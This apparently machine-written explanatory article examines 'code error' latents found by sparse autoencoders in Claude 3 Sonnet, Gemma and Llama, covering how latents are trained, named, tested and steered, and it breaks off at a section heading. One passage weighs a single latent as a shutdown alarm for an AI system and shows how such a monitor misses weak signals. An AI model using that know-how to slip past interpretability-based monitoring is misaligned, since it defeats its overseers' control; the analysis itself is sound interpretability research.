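# Code error features in language model dictionaries and how far they generalize

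## What a code error latent is and what it would mean for one to generalize

A large language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few components from a large learned set, called the SAE's dictionary. Each component in the dictionary is a latent, which many papers call a "feature". Some latents respond to a city, others to a script or a tone of voice. A code error latent responds most strongly to program code that contains a mistake, whether or not the text names the mistake. Anthropic described the best-known example in 2024, in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and public dictionaries for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models contain latents with similar labels.

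The label "code error" covers many kinds of mistakes in many programming languages, and a latent that fires on a misspelled variable in Python may not fire on a loop that stops one step early. Whether such a latent detects errors in general depends on what a latent is, where its label comes from, and what counts as an error.

### From activations to latents

A typical language model passes each token through a stack of layers. The layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Partway up the stack, the vector holds what the model has computed so far about that token in its context. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because working with it takes little compute and partly because they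 expected abstract concepts to appear there.

Why not read the model's own units, its neurons, one at a time? Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the standard reason: one neuron in their small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a vector in the space of activations, and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, and it is why a dictionary is normally larger than the layer it describes. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on it. (The case against neurons has weakened since. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,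 Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.)

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the latents' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

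$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\right]$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The second term includes the length $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$ because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

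A toy example with invented numbers shows the trade. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries and equals $(3, 4)$ on the token `rihgt`, a misspelling of `right` in a line of Python. The dictionary has three latents with directions of length one: $(1, 0)$ for Python code, $(0, 1)$ for misspelled words, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for misspellings in code. Two different sums give $(3, 4)$ exactly: strength 3 on the Python latent plus 4 on the misspelling latent, or strength 5 on the combined latent alone. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.7 for the first sum and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. The encoder can produce the second sum if the combined latent has weights of $(2, 1.5)$ and an offset of $-7$, which give $6 + 6 - 7 = 5$ on this token. Ordinary Python at $(3, 0)$ and a misspelling in prose at $(0, 4)$ both give $-1$, which ReLU turns into zero. With weights of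 $(1, -1)$ for the Python latent, $(-2, 1)$ for the misspelling latent, and no offsets, both are inactive on `rihgt`, but the Python latent is still active on ordinary Python and the misspelling latent on misspellings in prose.

The loss is slightly lower at a strength of 4.95 than at 5, because the reduction in the activity penalty outweighs the tiny reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists this shrinkage among the reasons for newer designs. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ highest scores on each token.

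Real dictionaries work the same way with far more latents. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries may therefore miss up to about a third of what the model was computing at that layer.

### How a latent gets its name

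The training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so a latent starts out as an index number. The usual way to name it is to collect the texts on which it fires and ask another language model what they have in common, which produces an automatic label. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains this method for lay readers. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any such description as a hypothesis, and count a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. Better evidence comes from predicting the latent's behaviour on unseen text, especially on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but lack it. For a code error latent, a hard negative might be correct code with ugly variable names, or a correct program in a forum thread about bugs.

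Naming a latent after a concept implies both specificity (when the latent is on, the concept is usually present) and sensitivity (when the concept is present, the latent is usually on), in the terms Bricken and colleagues use. Their example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and that share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. The latent is therefore specific, at least when it is strongly active. It is not fully sensitive, because it missed several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places.

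A latent's top examples can test only specificity, because the latent fired on all of them. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activations per latent on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text), and acknowledged that they had no comparably rigorous measure of sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) provided one in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, have it write ten similar ones, and count how many of those also activate the latent. In a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 latents had interpretability scores of at least 0.9, and 82 of those fired on half or fewer of the new texts. Bad imitations do not explain the failures, because human judges called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real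 examples, compared with 83% for actual examples.

That is about 6% of latents. But the method skips any latent with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and one that responds to a particular kind of programming mistake could easily be that rare, so I would not read the average as reassurance about code errors. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures sensitivity differently, by checking whether a latent stays on when someone paraphrases the text. Translating a buggy program from Python into C while keeping the bug would be a very demanding version of that test.

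### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary affects how broad a latent is. In Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, a single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest corresponded to two latents in the next and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. It might also turn one latent for code errors in a small dictionary into separate latents for undefined names, bad arguments and null pointers in a larger one. If a study finds only narrow latents, that may therefore reflect the size of its dictionary more than anything about the model.

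Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to find. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a more harmful variant. They found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that appears to detect words starting with S, and does so fairly well, but does not fire on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", fires instead, and its direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that part, switching off the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer. The sparsity penalty produces this whenever one concept always accompanies another, since one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. The toy dictionary above has the same defect, as its misspelling latent does not fire on the misspelling `rihgt`. A general error latent could likewise fail to fire on Java exceptions because a narrower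 latent fires instead, and this would not show that the model had missed the error.

Researchers disagree about how far these problems are inherent. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. But Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that many latents in small dictionaries reappear in all the larger ones, and that large enough dictionaries recover the broad concept as well as the narrow ones. They tested embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for search and comparison, so the result may not carry over to the models that write code.

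Rarity is a separate obstacle, and the sources agree more about it. In Peng and colleagues' theory, larger dictionaries cover rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary needs roughly a billion working latents before it has one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. An unusual mistake in a rarely used programming language may therefore have no latent of its own, even if the model recognizes it through some combination of other latents.

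Researchers in 2026 mostly judge dictionaries with SAEBench, a suite of proxy tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found two of its metrics unfit for use and the others noisier than the field assumes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed that dictionaries with partly random components score nearly as well as trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability). A good benchmark score is therefore poor evidence about any single latent.

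### What counts as an error in code

A syntactic error breaks the grammar of the language, so that the computer cannot parse the program at all: `print("hello"` lacks its closing parenthesis. A crashing error sits in grammatical code and stops it from compiling or running, as `1 / 0` does in Python. A logical error does neither. The program runs without complaint and gives the wrong result. The classic case is the off-by-one loop:

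```python
total = 0
for i in range(1, n):
    total += i
```

If the programmer wanted the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to `n`, this code is wrong because `range(1, n)` stops at `n - 1`. For `n = 5`, it gives 10 instead of 15.

Finer lists exist. *Agnostics* (2025), a paper on training models to program in many languages, sorts faulty programs by theme, including misread input, uninitialized variables, type errors, missing libraries and flawed algorithms, and lets one program fall under several. Its category for data types covers mistakes that stop a program as well as mistakes that yield wrong results. That is unavoidable, since the same mistake can do either depending on the language:

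| Code | Python | C | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name `rihgt` inside a function | Fails when the line runs | Does not compile | Fails when the line runs |
| `"3" + 4` | Fails when the line runs | Compiles, but gives a meaningless memory address | Legal, gives `"34"` |
| `1 / 0` | Fails when the line runs | Compiles, usually with a warning; often crashes | Legal, gives `Infinity` |
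| Loop that stops one step early | Wrong total | Wrong total | Wrong total |

Templeton and colleagues used the example of an undefined name, in a function that has `left + rihgt` where it should return `left + right`. A C compiler rejects the file, while Python accepts the definition and raises a NameError only when something calls the function. This counts as a crashing error in both languages because the grammar is valid but the name is undefined, though the error appears at different times and with different messages.

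Adding a string to a number is harder to classify, because in JavaScript it may not be an error. JavaScript evaluates `"3" + 4` by converting the 4 to text and joining the two, which gives `"34"`. The code is correct unless the programmer wanted 7, in which case it contains a logical error.

### Two questions, and three things a latent might track

Two questions follow for any code error latent.

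A latent that generalizes across languages should fire on the same mistake written in another language and stay quiet on correct code there. For example, `"3" + 4` is an error in Python but correct in JavaScript if the programmer intends `"34"`, so a latent that fires equally on both is tracking how the expression looks. Templeton and colleagues found that latents for basic Python syntax carried over to some extent to Java, a related language, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell, which gives reason to doubt that error latents transfer automatically.

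**Does it hold across kinds of error?** Typos and errors that cause crashes are visible in the code itself. A reader can spot `rihgt` by comparing it with the names defined above it, without knowing what the function is for. The off-by-one loop can't be spotted this way, because the same loop would be correct if the task were to add the numbers below `n`. A latent that fires on logical errors has to depend on the program's purpose as well as its text, which is much harder.

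A latent can generalize across programming languages without generalizing across kinds of error, or the reverse. For example, it could activate on undefined names in ten languages and on no other mistake, or on every kind of mistake but only in Python.

It can also be unclear what the latent detects when it fires. It might track mentions of an error, such as the word "bug", a line reading `TypeError`, or the traceback that Python prints after a crash. It might instead track an error in the code itself, or how likely the model is to fail at a task. These are hard to distinguish in ordinary examples because internet text that contains broken code very often contains the error message too, and problems that a model is likely to fail at tend to be followed by buggy code.

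It takes deliberate tests to tell whether a latent tracks bugs themselves, error messages, discussion of bugs, or likely failure. Deleting the error message while leaving the bug in place shows whether the latent still fires without the message. Putting correct code into a discussion of bugs shows whether it fires without a bug. To test for likely failure, one can read the latent before the model writes any code. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with Gemma 2, reading the activations at the last token of the prompt, and finds directions that predict whether the coming solution will be faulty. Those directions cannot be tracking a bug in the solution, because the model has not written it yet. They may reflect how hard the problem is.

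### Reading the scores

Studies that put numbers on any of this usually treat the latent as a yes-or-no detector. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for instance, counts a latent as saying "yes" whenever its strength is above zero. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of faulty items that set off an alarm. These are specificity and sensitivity under other names, though anyone who knows the terms from medicine should beware: there, specificity means the share of healthy people who test negative, which is a different quantity. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number that is high only when both are:

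$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An F1 score means little until one knows what a thoughtless rule would get. Consider a rule that answers "faulty" every time, on a set of programs where a share $p$ really is faulty. It never misses a faulty program, so its recall is 1. Its alarms are right exactly as often as programs are faulty, so its precision is $p$. Hence

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

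A rule that labels every program faulty gets an F1 of 0.667 when half the programs are faulty and 0.947 when 90% are. The Gemma 2 study reports an F1 of 0.821 for predicting errors. The always-faulty rule matches that once about 70% of the solutions fail, so whether 0.821 is a good score depends on how often the model gets the problems wrong.

F1 can also undervalue a latent. Suppose a latent never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the faulty programs, perhaps because it responds to crashes but not to logical errors. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.667. On a balanced set, a rule that flags every program as faulty gets the same score.

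AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, distinguishes the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 regardless of the share of faulty programs, and the always-faulty rule has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every program the same score. The narrow latent scores the faulty programs it catches above every correct program and scores those it misses the same as the correct ones, so its AUROC is 0.75.

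## Claude 3 Sonnet: one latent for typos, crashes and invalid input

The best-known code error latent is 1M/1013764. "1M" identifies the dictionary, the smallest of three that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and "1013764" is the latent's index. Templeton and colleagues published it in a May 2024 paper, which they posted on arXiv in May 2026. They wanted to know whether the dictionaries had captured anything deeper than topics and place names, and looked at programming because one can say precisely whether code is correct.

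All three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, take their input from the model's middle layer. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed inactive over ten million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves the largest with about 12 million working latents.

An average near the paper's upper bound of 300 active latents per token would be high for the time. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) mentions a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 for most models, though Joseph Bloom commented there that the true number might be very high.

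Templeton and colleagues used the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to measure how a word's rarity and the dictionary's size affect its chance of having a dedicated latent. Based on that relationship, a word that makes up roughly one token in a million has about an even chance of having one in the smallest dictionary. They did not check whether programming mistakes follow the same rule. If they do, this dictionary could have a latent for a broad concept like "something is wrong with this code" but not for most of the rarer mistakes.

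### From a misspelled variable to a negative count

The tests began with a short session in the Python interpreter:

```python
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The latent fires almost continuously once the misspelled name appears. The transcript stops after the call, before Python has printed anything, and doesn't contain the word "error", so the latent can't be responding to an error message here.

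The latent could still have been specific to Python, so Templeton and colleagues wrote the same function with the same typo in C and in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp in which the addition is written `(+ left rihgt)`. The latent fired on both, even though the languages look very different.

Next they checked whether the latent detects typos of any sort. In the example they print, a user asks for help with walking directions and writes "turn rihgt", and the latent does not fire. The misspelled string is the same as in the three programs, so the latent must depend on the code around it. (This is also the only one of these prompts that has the format of a chat message, a format absent from the dictionary's training text. A plain English sentence would have been a cleaner comparison.)

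One more control would have been useful here. Both of these functions are in Python:

```python
def add(left, rihgt):
    return left + rihgt

def add(left, right):
    return left + write
```

The version with `rihgt` in both places works because the spelling is consistent. The version with `write` contains no misspelled word, but it fails when called. The paper doesn't report testing either version, but a latent for code errors should fire only on the one with `write`, and a latent for misspellings in code should fire only on the one with `rihgt`.

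It approaches the same question by leaving typos behind. The latent fires on `1 / 0`, where nothing is misspelled. It also fires when a function that prints a message `n` times receives a negative number:

```python
>>> def repeat(message, n):
...     for _ in range(n):
...         print(message)
...
>>> repeat("hello", -1)
```

This prompt is the most informative because Python raises no error. `range(-1)` is an empty sequence, so the loop body never runs and the call prints nothing. The latent can therefore respond to a request that makes no sense even when the code runs without error.

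A less generous reading is that the latent tracks a predicted error message. Many Python functions reject negative numbers (`math.factorial(-1)` raises a ValueError, for instance), and Claude may have predicted that this one would too. Every code prompt above stops just where the computer's output would come, so such a latent would fire on all of them. The paper does not report what output Claude predicts for `repeat("hello", -1)`, which would help test this reading.

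### What the strongest examples have in common

Because hand-written prompts test only what their writers think of, Templeton and colleagues also looked through the texts in their dataset on which the latent fires and listed seven kinds of error they found. The table combines that list with the prompts. The last column follows from how programming languages work and does not come from the paper.

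| Mistake | Where the latent fired on it | Language | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled variable | Prompts | Python, C, Scheme | Refuses to compile (C) or fails when the line runs |
| Division by zero | Prompt and dataset | Python in the prompt | Fails in Python |
| Negative repeat count | Prompt | Python | Runs and prints nothing |
| Array overflow | Dataset | Not stated | Fails, or silently overwrites memory in C |
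| False assertion, such as `1==2` | Dataset | Not stated | Usually stops the program |
| String passed where an integer belongs | Dataset | Not stated | Depends on the language |
| String added to an integer | Dataset | Not stated | Depends on the language |
| Write to a null pointer, an address that points nowhere | Dataset | Not stated | Usually crashes |
| Exit with a nonzero code | Dataset | Not stated | Ends and reports failure to the operating system |

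The examples in the table vary widely, but none is a syntactic error, such as a missing parenthesis, and none resembles the loop that stops one step early. All of them except the negative repeat count can make a program crash or report failure in at least some languages.

The paper also prints eight of the strongest examples, and many of them fail on purpose, to demonstrate an error or test how software handles one. One has a function named `thisFunctionCrashes` that calls `undefinedVariable()`. A C++ template calls a method named `hahahaICrash()`. Other code tries to import `notAValidPythonModule`. A Python script opens an address at `wrong.host.badssl.com`, a site set up to have faulty security certificates, and catches the error. Another snippet writes the value `0xDEAD` to address zero.

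An ordinary bug is a mistake that its author did not intend and usually has not noticed. Most of the strongest examples do not fit that definition, and "code that is going to fail" describes them at least as well as "code with a bug in it". A script that ends with `exit 1` may be correct, since scripts are sometimes meant to report a failure. The hand-written prompts are better evidence that the latent responds to ordinary bugs, because the `add` function contains no explicit sign that it will fail.

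Judging by their syntax, the top examples include Lua, Lisp, C++, Python, a shell script and some form of BASIC, so the latent probably covers more languages than the three in the typo test. It is impossible to tell from top examples how much of the response comes from the code and how much from English words inside it, like "crash" and "wrong".

### Forcing the latent up and down

Activation tests show when a latent responds, but a latent could respond reliably to errors and have no effect on what the model does. Templeton and colleagues therefore steered it. Their method splits the residual stream vector into the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the remainder $\mathbf{e}$ that the dictionary misses:

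$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$$

They replace the strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ of one latent with a fixed value $c$, leave the other strengths and the remainder alone, and run the later layers on the result. Only one term of the reconstruction changes, so the new vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \bigl(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's direction. They do this at every token of the text. The value $c$ is a multiple of $m$, the highest strength that the latent reached on the dictionary's training data. Clamping to $3m$ adds $3m\,\mathbf{d}_i$ wherever the latent was inactive. Clamping to $-5m$ subtracts $5m\,\mathbf{d}_i$ where it was inactive and $6m\,\mathbf{d}_i$ where it was at its maximum. Since the encoder never outputs a negative number, $-5m$ is a strength that the latent cannot have in normal operation.

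Such extreme values were usually necessary. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed only one latent at a time, while related latents normally become active together. At about 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically breaks down and may repeat one token indefinitely.

For the upward test, they gave Claude the correct version of the function, `return left + right`, and clamped the latent to 3 times its maximum. Claude completed `add(1, 2)` with a made-up error report, which ended like this:

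```
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'int'
```

Python can add two integers, so it could not have produced this message. The message also refers to a file called `add.py`, although the code was typed directly into the interpreter. Claude reproduced the form of an error message and invented the content. This is roughly what one would expect if the direction represents failure in general, whereas a direction for undefined names in particular would more naturally have produced a NameError. This is a single output, though, and other prompts might have produced other messages.

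The downward test used the function with the typo. Without steering, Claude correctly predicts a NameError for `rihgt`. With the latent set to -5 times its maximum, Claude predicts `3`, which the function would return without the typo. Steering the latent up or down therefore influences whether Claude treats the code as broken.

This does not show that Claude needs the latent to detect the typo. Setting the latent to zero would test that, but the paper reports no such result for this latent. Clamping it to -5 times its maximum removes the signal and also pushes the activations far in the opposite direction, which could mask evidence of the typo in other latents.

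The third result surprised the researchers. They kept the latent at -5 times its maximum and added another `>>>`, the marker for a new line of user input, to the end of the prompt. Claude then rewrote the function with the correct variable name and called it. Templeton and colleagues warn that this behaviour is sensitive to the details of the prompt, but they take the fact that it happens at all as a sign of "a deep connection" between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs.

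That reading seems a bit strong. People often retype a function after it fails, so a new definition is a plausible next line anyway. With the model steered away from errors, `right` is by far the most likely word to follow `left +` in a function whose arguments are `left` and `right`. Claude could therefore have produced the corrected function without identifying what was wrong with the old one. Of the three steering results, this one is the weakest evidence about the latent.

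None of these experiments made Claude write a bug, but clamping another latent in the same dictionary, 1M/570621, did. This latent fires on security vulnerabilities. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 5 times its maximum, Claude wrote a C program that copies a string into a block of memory one byte too small, because it leaves no room for the zero byte that ends a C string. This off-by-one error may well cause no visible trouble when the program runs. The program also never frees the memory. The code error latent, by contrast, made Claude expect exceptions in correct code, so at least two latents are involved in what a programmer would call errors.

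The latent's steering results do not carry over to every direction that separates faulty code from correct code. Templeton and colleagues built a comparison direction for each of seven concepts on which latent steering had worked. They took the activations at the last token of one or two texts that had the concept and subtracted those of similar texts that lacked it. For gender bias and agreement, the resulting directions steered Claude about as well as the latents did. For the other five concepts, including code errors, the directions did not work, even after the researchers tuned their strength by hand. With so few examples, the difference also includes anything else that distinguishes the texts. The researchers note that directions built from more examples might do as well as latents or better.

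### How much breadth the tests establish

Templeton and colleagues concluded that the latent "represents a broad variety of errors in code". In a footnote, they say they have not shown that it covers all forms of error, and they suspect that many latents represent different kinds. Both statements fit the evidence, but it is weaker than the number of examples suggests.

The controlled comparison across programming languages covers only one typo, in three languages. Errors other than typos appear as prompts only in Python, so the evidence doesn't show whether the latent fires on `1 / 0` in C or on a negative count in Scheme. The dataset examples that add strings to integers come from unnamed languages. The paper also has no test in JavaScript, where `"3" + 4` is valid and could have served as the correct control.

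The transfer from Python to C and Scheme is still notable. Templeton and colleagues suspected that their more abstract latents would span many languages, but the code error latent was the only concrete case they had found. Because it is an exception among the code latents they describe, it is not a good example of what is typical in its dictionary.

The paper reports no test of a logical error. The closest example is `repeat("hello", -1)`, which raises no error, but a reader can see that a negative count is odd without knowing what the program is meant to do.

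Such a comparison may have been possible at the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Another latent in the small dictionary, 1M/697189, tracks functions that perform addition. It fires on the name `bar` if `bar` adds its arguments, but not if `bar` multiplies them. It also fires when `bar` only calls another function that does the adding. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 5 times its maximum, Claude described a function that multiplies as one that adds, and gave the output for 1 and 2 as 3. The activations at this layer therefore carry information about what a function does as well as how it looks. One could test whether the code error latent fires on a function called `add` that returns `x * y`, which runs but gives the wrong result for the purpose its name indicates. The paper does not report this experiment.

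The researchers also did not report a specificity rate for the code error latent or measure its sensitivity. They used Claude 3 Opus to grade specificity, but gave detailed results only for four latents they had picked for their simple interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They made a basic check of sensitivity for the Golden Gate latent, but not for the code error latent. When they fed in the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several human languages, the Golden Gate latent was the most active on average in every one.

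Sensitivity should be easier to measure for code than for most concepts. Templeton and colleagues explain that it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, but with code, one can run the programs in a large existing collection and record which ones crash and with what message. This would measure sensitivity to crashes in every language with an interpreter or compiler, though not sensitivity to logical errors.

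### Weak activations and false alarms

The most detailed criticism appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss new work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Aizi (2024) praised the paper and called the code error latent a favourite, but objected to naming latents after the texts that activate them most strongly. Aizi pointed to Anthropic's own grades for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, in which a typical text that activates the latent is graded "irrelevant". The name fits only at very high activation strengths, which by Aizi's reading of the graph make up less than 10% of the activations.

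Suppose someone wanted to shut an AI system down whenever its code error latent fired too much. Aizi predicts that the latent would also fire on many non-errors, and that raising the threshold to avoid these false alarms would cause it to miss real errors.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the latent is active on 1,000 tokens, strongly on 100 and weakly on 900, and that 95 of the strong activations and 200 of the weak ones come from faulty code. An alarm triggered by any activation would be right 295 times out of 1,000, or about 30% of the time. Requiring a strong activation would raise that to 95%, but the alarm would then miss 200 of the 295 tokens from faulty code, or about two thirds. These figures also leave out any faulty code on which the latent is never active.

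Nobody knows how often the code error latent fires on things other than errors. Aizi states that it does so often, but the evidence comes from the Golden Gate latent. The claim is a reasonable guess, since the paper reports that all four latents it graded become less specific at low activation strengths.

Templeton and colleagues anticipated part of the objection and suggest several reasons why weak activations fit a label less well. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a latent might fire weakly on related ideas. The dictionary might be imperfect, overlapping directions might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong. They expect very weak activations to mean little, and report that rounding them down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. They also note that the strongest activations have the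 most influence on the model's behaviour.

A commenter who had written a paper with Aizi made a similar point, and proposed weighting each activation by its strength instead of counting them all equally. In the invented example, if strong activations have a strength of 10 and weak ones a strength of 1, the total is 1,900, of which 1,150 comes from faulty code, so the latent is about 61% right instead of 30%. The weighted figure is a fairer summary of what the latent contributes to the model. Weighting does not help the alarm much, because an alarm has to classify each case separately, and most of the errors in the example are among the weak activations.

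The same commenter raised a harder problem. Code errors might also show up as weak activations of other latents, which matter only when several occur together. An alarm based on a single latent would then miss them. The commenter thought Anthropic's steering experiment was evidence against this, saying that Claude no longer predicted an error once the code error latent was removed. But the experiment clamped the latent to -5 times its maximum, which could override whatever the other latents contributed, so the possibility remains open.

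Aizi replied that for interpretation it might be best to hide every activation below about half of a latent's maximum. That would make the labels more accurate, but an error detector with the same cutoff would miss any error that activates the latent more weakly.

### Whether a larger dictionary has the same latent

The paper does not report whether the two larger dictionaries contain a counterpart of 1M/1013764. They might contain a similar latent, several narrower ones if it splits, or none. Aizi offered some indirect evidence on how consistent the dictionaries are. An appendix to the paper lists further latents that might matter for safety, and 22 of these come from the smallest dictionary. Aizi found a related entry from the 34-million dictionary for 7 of them, including a close match for a latent for biological weapons. He found none for the other 15, which include latents for phishing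 attacks and for the word "vulnerability" in discussions of computer security. Aizi concluded that the method does not find a consistent set of latents, and that whether it finds any particular one might depend on chance.

The tally compares two lists that Anthropic's researchers compiled by hand, which weakens it as evidence. A commenter saw no reason to think the lists were complete and offered to bet, at 80% confidence, that a search of the larger dictionary would find at least some of the missing latents. Aizi accepted that the lists might be incomplete but wondered how the researchers had found the entries, since some of them form neat pairs across the two dictionaries. According to the paper, Templeton and colleagues mostly wrote prompts about a concept and looked at which latents activated. This partly answers Aizi's question, because similar prompts would lead to similar latents in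 both dictionaries. It also means that concepts nobody searched for in the larger dictionary would be missing from its list.

The matching also involves judgement. Aizi found no counterpart for a latent on betrayal and friends turning on each other, but the larger dictionary's list has one for people who reveal their true goals after a triggering event, which another reader might have counted as a match.

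The code error latent is not among the 22, so the tally provides no direct evidence about it. The paper gives other reasons to expect gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

Training a dictionary only on code might make room for kinds of error that a general dictionary leaves out. The commenter who proposed weighting had trained a dictionary only on chess and got only chess latents, and expected that one trained on code would contain only code latents. Outsiders cannot train such a dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet, or run the missing JavaScript and sensitivity tests on 1M/1013764, because Anthropic has never released the model's weights.

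## Gemma and Llama dictionaries: latents labelled as programming errors

Google and Meta publish the weights of their Gemma and Llama models, so outsiders can run tests on these models that they cannot run on Claude 3 Sonnet. Several groups have published dictionaries for them, and some of the latents are labelled as programming errors. These labels are similar to the one for Anthropic's latent 1M/1013764, but there is much less evidence for them.

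### The public dictionaries

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered the next generation, Gemma 3. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the interpretability company Goodfire introduced one dictionary for each model. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters (Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion).

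| Collection | Models | Layers | Latents per dictionary | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | 16,384 to about 1 million | Same kind of text as Gemma 1's training data |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | All | About 16,000 to 1 million | Same kind of text as Gemma 3's training data, plus chats for the chat versions |
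| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | About 32,000 or 128,000 | SlimPajama, a public collection that includes GitHub and Stack Exchange |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 50 and layer 19 | Not stated | Probably chatbot conversations |

The Gemma dictionaries use the JumpReLU design, and their loss counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

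Here $\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$ is the number of latents with a strength above zero. Shrinking the strengths no longer reduces the penalty, but the penalty is still smaller for one active latent than for two, so a narrow error latent can still absorb part of a broad one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the newer release, credits Matryoshka training with fixing some flaws of the first release. Matryoshka training requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which should help preserve broad latents.

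### How to read a latent's page

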